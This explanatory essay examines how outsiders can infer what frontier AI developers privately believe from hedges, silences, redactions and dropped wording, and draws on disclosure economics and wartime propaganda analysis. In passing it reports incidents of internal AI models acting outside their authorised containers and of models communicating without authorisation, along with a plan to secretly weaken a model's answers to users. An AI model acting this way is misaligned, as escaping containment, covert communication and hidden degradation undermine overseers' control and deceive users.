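# Inferring what AI developers know from where their public statements are guarded

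## What would it mean to infer a belief from a guarded statement?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, know much about those models that outsiders cannot check. They run most of the tests, keep the internal logs and decide what to publish. They also word their public statements carefully, and reporters, regulators and others who study those statements professionally often try to infer what a company privately thinks from its evasions and qualifications. A statement is guarded when its speaker avoids, softens, leaves out or words narrowly something they could have said plainly.

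With each major model, developers publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons. It added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

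So a reader learns that the official answer is no and that somebody hesitated over it, but the wording doesn't show how much. The people who approved the sentence may have thought the model was 95% likely to be under the threshold, or 55%. They may even have suspected that it was over, but found the test results just weak enough to report otherwise. Can someone outside the company tell which?

### Five forms of guardedness

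The plainest form of guardedness is silence on a point that an outsider expected the developer to cover. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September about the company's reply to an earlier letter. He complained that the reply did not address how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the closed computing environment meant to hold it. This is Casar's account, and questioners tend to be quick to call an answer incomplete.

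A non-answer is a reply that refuses, claims inability or postpones. Two days before Casar's complaint, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was conducting an in-depth analysis of the same group of incidents and "will share more in the coming weeks".

Hedges limit how far a speaker is committed to a claim. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. A single adverb can also be a hedge. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company calling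 GPT-6.2 Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That sentence alone does not show whether a model used only inside OpenAI met the threshold earlier. Mowshowitz, often a harsh reader of these documents, gave OpenAI credit for admitting the point rather than dodging it.

Dropped wording is a phrase that appears in an earlier version but not in a later one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a news report on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic stated in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

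The last form is visible redaction, in which a developer removes passages from a document before letting others read it and marks where they were. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that its reviewers saw a version with five passages that Anthropic redacted for the public.

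These forms differ in how easily an outsider can notice them. Anyone can see a redaction and roughly where it falls. Readers notice silence only if they expected a statement, and they notice a deleted phrase only if they kept the old text or find a changelog.

It is also easy to read too much into dropped wording. In the executive summary of its June card, Anthropic first rated alignment risk, the risk from a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, as "low". The rating in the body of the card was "very low", and on 25 June the company corrected the summary to match. Before then, a suspicious reader could have taken the mismatch as a sign that Anthropic privately thought the risk was higher, but it was apparently a drafting error. Anthropic also removed the word "further" from a passage on safeguards against using Fable 5 to build frontier language models, in this case because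 the safeguards themselves had changed. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the company had planned to weaken the model's answers to such requests without telling the user, and dropped the secrecy after an outcry.

Other edits are more informative. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, and three days later it narrowed a claim about red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The testing had covered only one key component of a monitoring system. An outsider who compared the two versions could learn something definite about Anthropic's safeguards but little about what anyone there had believed.

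### Four things an outsider might want to recover

A reader of OpenAI's "cannot rule out" might be trying to infer any of four things. The first is a fact about the model, namely whether Astra can break into well-defended systems unaided. The second is a private belief, meaning what OpenAI's decision-makers thought was true on 7 August but had not said publicly. The third is an intention, such as whether the company meant to release Astra regardless. The fourth and least ambitious is awareness that the topic is sensitive, which requires only that somebody at OpenAI knew it would alarm people. It is easy to start with evidence of that awareness and end with a conclusion about what Astra can do.

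Developers can be wrong about their own systems, so an outsider can infer a developer's belief correctly and still be wrong about the facts. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were still off for this traffic, and later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Its staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that deliberate testing did not explain, along with a sample of those that it did, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company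 has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, so an outsider who had correctly inferred its belief at the time would have had the wrong rating.

A developer's published position can also be more cautious than its beliefs. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", while noting that its own arguments "likely still support" the older rating of "very low". A reader who took "low" as a direct report of what those arguments implied would have overestimated the risk. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models contains a subtler case. It says "we are treating" the three models as High capability in cybersecurity, which commits the company to a set of safeguards but leaves open whether anyone thinks the models meet that level. In the August post on Astra, the company described one of those models as "assessed at" High.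 Someone's view may have become firmer, or a different person may have written the second sentence.

A developer's plans for a model are weak evidence of what it believes about the model. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best public one, and is not slowing development broadly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz offers several possible reasons, each sufficient on its own. Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work, may think it too dangerous to release, or may worry that releasing it would speed up other developers. Only some of these reasons involve a frightening belief about the model. A developer may also plan to release a model despite holding such a belief. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path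 to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and described the stronger safeguards under which it would release the model.

Sensitivity is the easiest of the four to establish, and the least informative. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that figures on how a company divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. A developer that leaves such figures out knows they are sensitive, but the figures themselves may be unremarkable. Developers have many other reasons for caution, which need separate treatment. Sometimes an outsider learns that a withheld matter is important but still cannot tell whether it is reassuring or worrying. Anthropic asked an instance of its model Claude to review the August risk report before publication, with access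 to internal documents and chat channels. According to The Next Web, Claude objected that the company had fully redacted an incident that Claude ranked among the most informative about model alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Readers now know that the incident matters but not what happened.

### Whose belief?

"The developer believes" is shorthand that works badly when staff disagree. In the same review, Claude wrote that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. Some of them presumably thought "very low" was right when Anthropic published "low", so it is hard to say what the company believed. The published rating was the outcome of a decision, and a group can settle on a rating that few of its members would have chosen by themselves.

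One part of a company can also know something that never reaches the people in charge. Casar's letter refers to OpenAI's report on an incident of its own. By Casar's account, the company acknowledged there that an internal team had noticed models communicating without authorisation as early as late May. Nobody escalated the significance of what the team had seen. Whether "OpenAI knew" in June depends on whether the team counts as OpenAI. Defining a company's private belief as what its decision-makers believe gives a usable answer (they did not know, if nobody told them), but it leaves out what the team knew, which might matter a great deal to a regulator or a court. And where the decision-makers disagree, there may be no single belief to infer, only a range of opinions and a rule for settling the disagreement.

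### Who speaks, and in what documents

Frontier developers make public statements in several kinds of document. When a model comes out, the company usually publishes a launch post, which is advertising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The system card is drier and meant for more technical readers. Companies revise it, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes addenda and dated updates as well as full cards. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports, which cover several models at once, including internal ones. According to Mowshowitz, the August report was 186 pages long and covered events only up to a month before publication. Developers also have standing policies that define thresholds such as High and Critical. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since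 September 2023.

Companies also answer legislators by letter and give statements to reporters. Anthropic told *Wired* "We made the wrong tradeoff" about its hidden safeguards, which is much blunter language than a system card uses. Executives and prominent scientists also give interviews and post on social media, where it can be unclear whether they are speaking for the company. For example, the scientist Yann LeCun dismissed human-level AI as too distant to worry about while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was naming it as the company's goal. Commenters on an older forum post, *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?*, argued over whether LeCun represented Meta, and one replied that he was not in charge of AI there.

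A company that is guarded in its system card may be much less guarded with a regulator, in documents that never reach the public. Charnock and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model reports that describe how developers use a model in their own work.

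### When guardedness counts as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a degree of belief. Its odds form suits this problem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare how probable a hypothesis is with how probable its denial is, so a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. The prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that statement if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If a given hedge is twice as probable from a worried company as from an unworried one, a reader who started at 1 to 3 should move to 2 to 3, or 40%. (Putting defensible numbers on real passages is a harder matter.)

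Guarded wording is evidence that a company holds a belief only if the company would be more likely to use that wording with the belief than without it. If it would have written the same careful sentence either way, the likelihood ratio is one, and the reader should not change their estimate of what the company believes, however uneasy the sentence sounds.

One hypothesis is that on 7 August OpenAI's decision-makers already thought Astra was probably Critical. It is easy to imagine them writing "cannot rule out" if so. But the rule also requires us to estimate how probable the phrase would have been if they were honestly unsure, and there are grounds for thinking it fairly probable. OpenAI wrote that the evaluations came from "the past few days", that they were preliminary, and that it had reached its conclusion only the night before. The 1 September announcement is strong evidence about what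 Astra can do but weak evidence about what anyone thought on 7 August, because OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations in the meantime.

The ratio can also fall below one. Suppose a company that privately expected the worst would usually publish nothing until it was certain. A company that was still unsure would then be more likely to publish a prompt, worried-sounding hedge, so a reader who saw one should think it less probable than before that the company expected the worst. Whether developers behave this way depends on what they could lose by speaking and how their audience interprets silence.

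## When does silence reveal what a speaker knows?

Economists have worked out conditions under which silence reveals everything a speaker knows. If listeners assume that a silent speaker has the worst possible news, anyone with better news has a reason to speak, and only speakers with the worst news stay quiet. Economists call this unravelling. AI developers rarely meet all the conditions, but the conditions are still useful because what an outsider can conclude from a silence depends on which ones fail.

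### How unravelling works

Suppose many companies have each tested a product, and each result is a whole number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally likely. Outsiders know that every company has a result. A company can either publish its true result or say nothing, and it wants outsiders to think the result is high.

If nobody publishes, outsiders estimate every company's result at 3, the average of the numbers 1 to 5. Companies with a 4 or a 5 publish to beat that estimate. Silence now comes only from companies with a 1, 2 or 3, and outsiders who realise this lower their estimate to 2. Companies with a 3 therefore publish too, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 1.5, and then companies with a 2 publish. Only companies with a 1 are still silent, since they neither gain nor lose by publishing, and outsiders correctly read silence as a 1. This is the only stable outcome, and companies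 and outsiders who reason well enough can reach it without going through the rounds in real time.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied the same logic to vague statements. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. If the seller truthfully says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By this reasoning, if a developer reports that its safeguards stopped "more than 90%" of attacks, readers should conclude that the true figure is barely above 90%.

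In the same year, Milgrom proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. It is sensible to read a launch post the same way when it lists eight test scores and the company probably ran fifty tests.

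The argument depends on many conditions. The speaker must have the information, and the listener must know this. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which few real buyers can do. The speaker must be unable to lie, and checking a statement must cost nothing, as with Grossman's example of the weight of a diamond. Disclosure must also cost nothing. The speaker must always want the listener's estimate to be higher, and the listener must know that too. The listener must be able to respond to small differences, for instance by paying slightly more for a slightly better product. Finally, the listener must be sceptical about silence, and the speaker must expect this.

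A developer's score on a public benchmark comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since other people can rerun the test once the model is released. Casar asked Anthropic how many times an internal model had acted outside its container. That number is much further from meeting them, because outsiders can't check it and may not know whether the company keeps count.

### Silence from cost and silence from ignorance

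A disclosure cost is what a speaker loses by revealing something, apart from how good or bad the news is. Charnock and colleagues note that describing internal security and monitoring could create security problems for a developer, however good the monitoring is. They also expect developers to be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. The unravelling argument already covers that reluctance, because it comes from the news being bad rather than from a disclosure cost.

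The best-known model with a fixed disclosure cost is Verrecchia's, from 1983. Let a speaker's news be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let disclosure cost an amount c. Speakers with news above some threshold t disclose, and the rest stay silent. Listeners value silence at the average of the silent group, which is t/2. A speaker whose news is exactly t must be indifferent between the two choices, so

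t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If c, the loss from disclosing, is 0.1, everyone with news below 0.2 stays silent and listeners value silence at 0.1. Listeners know that the news is in the bottom fifth but not where in it. If c is 0.3, everyone with news below 0.6 stays silent, including some whose news is better than average. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses and listeners learn nothing from silence. An outsider interpreting a developer's silence therefore needs some idea of how much the developer would have lost by speaking.

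Dye, in 1985, and Jung and Kwon, in 1988, studied a different obstacle. Disclosure is free, but with probability q the speaker has no news and can't prove it. A speaker with bad news can then hide among the uninformed. The silent group contains the uninformed, whose news would average 1/2, and informed speakers with news below t, who average t/2. Listeners' estimate after silence is

[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

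A speaker is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when their news equals the audience's estimate after hearing nothing. If news is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and a share q of speakers are uninformed, this threshold is t = √q/(1 + √q). When a quarter of speakers are uninformed, the threshold is 1/3. Then 25% of all speakers are silent because they know nothing and another 25% (a third of the remaining three-quarters) are silent because their news is bad, so half of silent speakers are hiding something.

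The prior odds that a speaker holds bad news are 1 to 3. Speakers with bad news are always silent, and a third of the others are too, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and, by Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are even. More generally, if a fraction q of speakers are uninformed, the fraction of silent speakers with bad news is 1 − √q. This is 80% when q is 4% and 20% when q is 64%.

Anthropic says its silence in February about the missing filters on contractors' platforms was an oversight. If so, an outsider who took it for concealment would have been wrong.

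Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that Verrecchia's and Dye's models are special cases of one theory. Each speaker has a disclosure cost that listeners can't see. It may be the same for everyone, vary from speaker to speaker, or depend on the news itself. A speaker discloses if the news minus the cost is at least as good as what listeners assume about silent speakers. Call that assumption P, the news x and the cost c. In equilibrium

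P = E[x | x < P + c],

which means that listeners' estimate after silence equals the true average news of those who choose silence. If everyone's cost is zero, full unravelling follows. If everyone has the same positive cost, the result is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is zero for some speakers and infinite for the others, the result is Dye's, because having no information to disclose is equivalent to having information that is infinitely costly to disclose.

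The general version also covers cases that neither older model does. Suppose half of speakers can disclose without loss and the other half would lose 0.4. The formula gives P of about 0.28, so the first group discloses any news above 0.28, while the second discloses only news above 0.68. A company in the first group would therefore report a mediocre 0.3, while one in the second would withhold a good 0.65. Nearly a fifth of the silent speakers have better news than average.

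Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to earnings forecasts that company managers had chosen to publish. A substantial share of the forecasts contained bad news, which the classic models rule out. The estimated costs were high on average and varied a lot between companies.

Bertomeu and colleagues also found that silence can have more than one stable meaning. In one example, the cost of disclosure is fixed at 3 and the population mixes weaker and stronger firms. If listeners value silence at about 2.9, few strong firms stay silent and the estimate is correct. If listeners value it at about 5.8, many strong firms stay silent and that estimate is correct too. A third equilibrium, at about 3.7, is odd because a higher cost there leads to more disclosure. They argue for the equilibrium with the highest estimate and the least disclosure. An outsider who knew the cost and the distribution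 of news might still need to know which equilibrium speakers and listeners had settled into.

### How people respond to silence in practice

People and firms stay silent for many reasons. A firm might withhold good news now because regular disclosure would make a later silence harder to explain. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, removed such complications by running the basic game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In the 2018 revision, 324 people played 45 rounds each, in anonymous pairs that changed each round. A computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, which the sender could either report truthfully or withhold. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of a half. Both players knew that receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones. Reporting was free and every sender knew the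 number, so in theory every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should guess 1 after silence.

Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the game. In one, players kept the same role throughout and never learned the result of any round. In another, they switched roles at random, also without feedback. In the third, they switched roles and learned the secret number and the receiver's guess after each round.

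| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
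| Average guess after a silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling started with the highest numbers and stalled around 2, because receivers guessed too high after silence and a sender with a 2 did better by staying silent. Senders seem to have understood this. When Jin and colleagues asked players in fixed roles what receivers guessed after a silence, senders' answers averaged 2.27, close to the true average of 2.24. Receivers were less accurate about senders. They underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, and so overestimated the numbers that silent senders held.

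A receiver who followed the theory and always guessed 1 after a silence would also have been wrong about half the time. In the version with fixed roles and no feedback, the reporting rates imply that silent senders had a 1 in 49% of cases, a 2 in 35%, a 3 in 11%, and a 4 or 5 in the remaining 5%.

Feedback helped a lot, but only when it was immediate and about the receiver's own guess. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46. Receivers in fixed roles without feedback still guessed 2.18 when the true average was 1.59. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't noticeably reduce receivers' losses. Jin and colleagues also showed players how often senders in their session had reported each number, but guesses in the next five rounds didn't change significantly. In an earlier column on VoxEU, an economics site, the same researchers had described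 this kind of summary as effective, but their revised results don't support that.

Readers of AI developers' statements are mostly in the position of the receivers without feedback. They rarely learn what a redacted passage contained, and if they do, it is usually long after they interpreted it.

Film releases provide a test outside the laboratory. Studios usually show films to critics before release, and filmgoers who reason as the theory requires should take it as a bad sign when a studio doesn't. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics, who later rated these films on average about 32 percentile points lower than the others. Yet the withheld films earned 20% to 30%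 more at the box office than comparable films reviewed in advance. Filmgoers also rated them lower than the critics' scores would predict, which suggests that they had expected better films.

Brown and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal, since studios may withhold from critics only the films that benefit from it. The premium was also small and statistically weak before 2006. From then on it was large, and the share of films that studios withheld rose from about 6% to about 18%. Studios may have been learning how little filmgoers inferred from missing reviews.

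If most of a speaker's audience is credulous, the speaker can safely stay silent about middling news as well as terrible news, so silence is weaker evidence of terrible news. What an outsider should infer from a developer's silence therefore depends partly on whom the developer had in mind. A company worried about a few sceptical specialists should disclose more than one that is mainly addressing customers, and its remaining silences should be more worrying.

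### When a warning also informs a rival

So far the speaker has had one audience, which it wants to impress, but a developer that discovers a dangerous capability has at least two. People who maintain vulnerable software need to hear about the danger so they can fix the software, but competitors will hear too and may conclude that the developer has pulled ahead. Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. The paper's example is Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which OpenAI's chief executive called fear-based marketing.

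In the model, a laboratory may have found verifiable evidence of a hazard. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone but a rival could still catch up. The laboratory either issues a public warning or says nothing. A warning proves that the hazard exists and prompts defenders to act, but does not directly reveal the laboratory's progress. The rival then decides whether to accelerate its own research. Accelerating looks riskier to the rival if the hazard is confirmed, but more profitable if it suspects that the laboratory is advanced.

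A numerical example needs six quantities:

- Of laboratories that find a hazard, 60% are advanced (q = 0.6).
- After a warning, the rival gains by accelerating only if the probability that the laboratory is advanced exceeds 40% (u = 0.4).
- An acceleration costs an advanced laboratory 2 and any other laboratory 1 (K_H = 2, K_L = 1).
- Issuing a warning brings the laboratory a benefit of 1.4, mostly from the protection that follows (b = 1.4).
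- Preparing the warning costs an amount that varies evenly between 0 and 4 (C = 4).

If the rival never accelerated, laboratories of both kinds would warn equally often, whenever their preparation cost was below 1.4. A warning would leave the probability of "advanced" at 60%, and the rival would want to accelerate after all. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 to gain 1.4 and would never warn. Every warning would then come from a laboratory that wasn't advanced, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The only equilibrium is in between. Ding's formula for the probability of acceleration is b/b†, where

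b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2 + 0.8 = 2.8,

so the rival accelerates after half of all warnings.

An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 1 if it warns, so it warns only when preparation costs less than 0.4, which happens 10% of the time. Any other laboratory expects to lose 0.5, so it warns when preparation costs less than 0.9, which happens 22.5% of the time. Of every 100 laboratories with hazard evidence, 6 advanced ones and 9 others warn. A laboratory that warns therefore has a 6/15, or 40%, probability of being advanced, which is exactly the probability at which the rival is indifferent.

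The other 85 say nothing, and 54 of them are advanced. For an observer who already knows that a laboratory has found a hazard, silence raises the probability of "advanced" from 60% to about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.775, or about 1.16. The observer learns very little from the silence because most laboratories of both kinds would have been silent anyway, even though fear of the rival does keep advanced laboratories quiet.

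Most outsiders don't know whether a laboratory has found a hazard. In Ding's illustration, 20% of projects produce hazard evidence, and only 10% of projects without it are advanced. With those figures added, the probability that a laboratory is advanced is 20% before anyone speaks. A warning raises it to 40%, while silence lowers it only to about 19%, because laboratories with nothing to report are silent too. An outsider who took silence as a sign that a laboratory was secretly ahead would be wrong, because silence makes that slightly less likely.

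Ding also shows that the rival's behaviour can change even when what a warning implies about progress does not. Suppose a government subsidy raises the benefit of warning from 1.4 to 2. Both kinds of laboratory now warn more often, and the rival accelerates after about 71% of warnings instead of 50%. The probability of "advanced" after a warning is still 40%, so someone who studied only the published warnings would notice only that there were more of them. Adding a confidential channel to defenders can have the opposite effect on the rival. In Ding's illustration, it cuts the rate of acceleration after a public warning from about 61% to 8%, again without changing what a public warning implies about progress.

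The model omits several things that matter when interpreting real statements. A laboratory can warn or stay silent but can't hedge, and a warning about a hazard can't be false. Real announcements often include test scores, from which a rival can learn about progress directly. The model has only one rival and one decision, so nobody has to worry about a reputation for concealment or about documents coming out later. It also doesn't let the laboratory choose whether to look for hazards, although real companies sometimes can. Economists have long recognised that a seller may avoid testing a product so that nobody can demand the results.

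Ding's conclusion about who keeps quiet also requires that a rival could still catch up. If the lead were so large that news of it would discourage competitors, advanced laboratories would have more reason to speak. Ding's result that the probability of "advanced" stays at exactly 40% requires that all rivals have the same threshold for accelerating. If their thresholds differ, a subsidy raises that probability somewhat.

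Nobody has tested the model on AI developers. Ding writes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that developers react to rumours of progress. OpenAI says it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### When vagueness is stable

Even when listeners can verify everything, a speaker may settle for a vague statement. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that unravelling can fail if the listener has only a few possible responses. In the earlier example with results from 1 to 5, imagine a regulator who approves a product if the expected result is at least 3.5. Companies with a 2, 3, 4 or 5 can all truthfully state "at least 2". The average of those four numbers is 3.5, so the regulator approves. A company with a 5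 could prove its result but would gain nothing by doing so. Grossman's buyer would read "at least 2" as exactly 2, but only because a seller with a higher result could have proved it and charged more.

Capability thresholds can also make silence less informative. If readers care only which side of a threshold a model is on, a developer whose model is far below it has no more reason to give details than one whose model is just below. Outsiders shouldn't infer that the margin is narrow because the developer gives no number.

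Many of the statements that outsiders most want to interpret can't be verified, such as "We believe the risk is low," which describes a state of mind. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct consequences for the speaker, nobody can verify it, and the speaker could send it whatever the truth was. Crawford and Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. Silence has no special status in their model, because a speaker with terrible news can claim to have good news. Whether listeners should believe anything the speaker says depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree.

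Suppose a model's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A regulator wants to set safeguards at exactly that level, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance from what they want. Exact reports can't be credible, because if the regulator believed them, a developer whose model had a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4.

The two sides can still communicate with two vague words. Let "low" mean anything from 0 to 0.7 and "high" anything above that. The regulator responds to "low" with safeguards at 0.35 and to "high" with safeguards at 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at 0.7 would like 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent. Developers below 0.7 prefer to say "low" and those above prefer "high", so both words are honest. With this much disagreement no equilibrium has three informative words,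 and if the developer wanted safeguards lighter by 0.25 or more, even two wouldn't work. (There is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores whatever the developer says.)

The developer in this example knows the exact risk. It says only "low" because the regulator would have no reason to believe anything more precise, not because it is hiding a worse figure. A reader who understands the situation learns only that the risk is below 0.7. "Low" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "high" because the developer is biased towards lighter safeguards.

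A hedge such as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" falls between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. No outsider could check on 7 August what the company's decision-makers believed, but leaks, lawsuits or test results might later reveal it. A company that expects this has some reason not to mislead, and the reason is stronger when exposure is more likely or would harm the company more. If exposure is unlikely and would do little harm, readers can at most infer the range of beliefs for which the company would have used the phrase.

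## How often were readers of German, Soviet and Chinese official statements right?

To check an inference about a speaker's private belief, an outsider needs documents, testimony or data that later show what the speaker thought at the time. Most readers of official statements never get such evidence. The Americans who monitored German radio during the Second World War did, because the Allies captured many German documents, including the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Analysts who later read Soviet and Chinese statements used similar methods but had much less evidence to check their inferences against.

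### Working backwards from a broadcast

In February 1941, the United States set up an official service to monitor foreign radio. It later became part of the CIA as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS). One FBIS analyst spent two years reconstructing the service's methods from old files and interviews. The resulting memo, *Research on Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), is informative and rather favorable to the service.

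Harold Graves, who had run a listening project at Princeton before helping to organise the service, recalled that he had no idea how to analyse propaganda until someone told him that being scientific meant classifying and counting. The psychologist Jerome Bruner and others designed a complex coding system, but the analysts later abandoned it. They also decided against the political scientist Harold Lasswell's counting methods, which simplified too much and were too slow for their deadlines. By then they had begun to see patterns without counting.

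The wartime analysts instead reasoned backwards. Alexander George, who was one of them, later set out the chain they followed. A country's leaders assess their situation, form expectations about what will happen next and choose a policy. The policy gives the propagandists a goal, such as preparing the public for bad news, and they choose techniques to achieve it. An outsider hears only the resulting broadcast. The analyst uses the broadcaster's past behaviour to infer what goal would explain the broadcast, and then what expectation, policy or circumstance would explain the goal.

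Graves explained this to Congress in 1944 with the example of a boy who has been in a fight. When his parents ask who won, he says the other boy didn't fight fair, so they know he lost. Graves argued that, in the same way, the war may be going badly for Germany when German radio circulates atrocity stories. As FBIS points out, congressmen could follow the inference about the boy because they knew how boys talk. They would have needed to know what German radio had done after earlier defeats to accept the inference about Germany.

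Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* quotes the service's first analytic report, released on 6 December 1941, which warned that Tokyo radio had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The Japanese government had decided on war on 1 December, so the analysts had read the direction of its policy correctly. But they couldn't say where or when Japan would attack, and the broadcasters themselves are unlikely to have known. The analysts also had little basis for comparison with earlier periods of tension, since the service had opened its bureau for Japanese broadcasts only in October.

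### What George's 81% measures

After the war George compared the analysts' inferences about Germany with the captured documents and published the results in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). According to FBIS, he found that 81% of the inferences were accurate. This is probably the best available figure for this kind of work, but it is easy to misuse.

A CIA review of Alexander L. George's book *Propaganda Analysis* shows that the percentage covers only the inferences George could score. He could score an inference only if it was definite enough to be wrong and a document settled whether it was right. FBIS repeats the percentage without giving the number of inferences behind it. If George could score 80% of all the inferences, somewhere between 65% and 85% of the whole set were right, depending on the ones he couldn't score. If he could score only half, the range was about 40% to 90%.

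The selection probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Leaders tend to write down their thoughts on the matters that most concern them, and they organise their propaganda around the same matters, so analysts should find it easier to infer leaders' views on these than on subjects that left no trace in the files. But the scoring also excludes inferences so vague that almost nothing could have contradicted them, and counting those as successes would have raised the figure.

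The 81% also doesn't show how much the broadcasts added, because some of the inferences would have been obvious to anyone who followed the war in the newspapers. If such a person would have been right 70% of the time, listening to German radio improved the odds of being right from about 2.3 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1, which by Bayes' rule corresponds to a likelihood ratio of less than 2. If the newspaper reader would have been right only half the time, the ratio is more than 4. Without knowing how often that reader would have been right, an outsider can't tell from George's percentage how informative a typical broadcast was.

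Besides scoring inferences, George tried in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956) to reconstruct and codify the methods that had succeeded. A method can look better than it is if nobody examines how often the same reasoning failed. The book's 20 case studies do include failures. In one, about the Allied invasion of North Africa in November 1942, American analysts kept searching for German views of an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe because nobody had briefed them to look for German worries about North Africa.

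### When did Germany expect to use its V-weapons?

As Allied bombing grew heavier in 1943, German leaders promised their people *Vergeltung*, or retaliation. Germany was developing what became the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket, but many in Britain doubted that the weapons existed. The government's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, called the rocket "a mare's nest". TIME's *World Battlefronts One Fell Stroke* reported a British poll in which 59% thought the Nazis were bluffing about their secret weapon.

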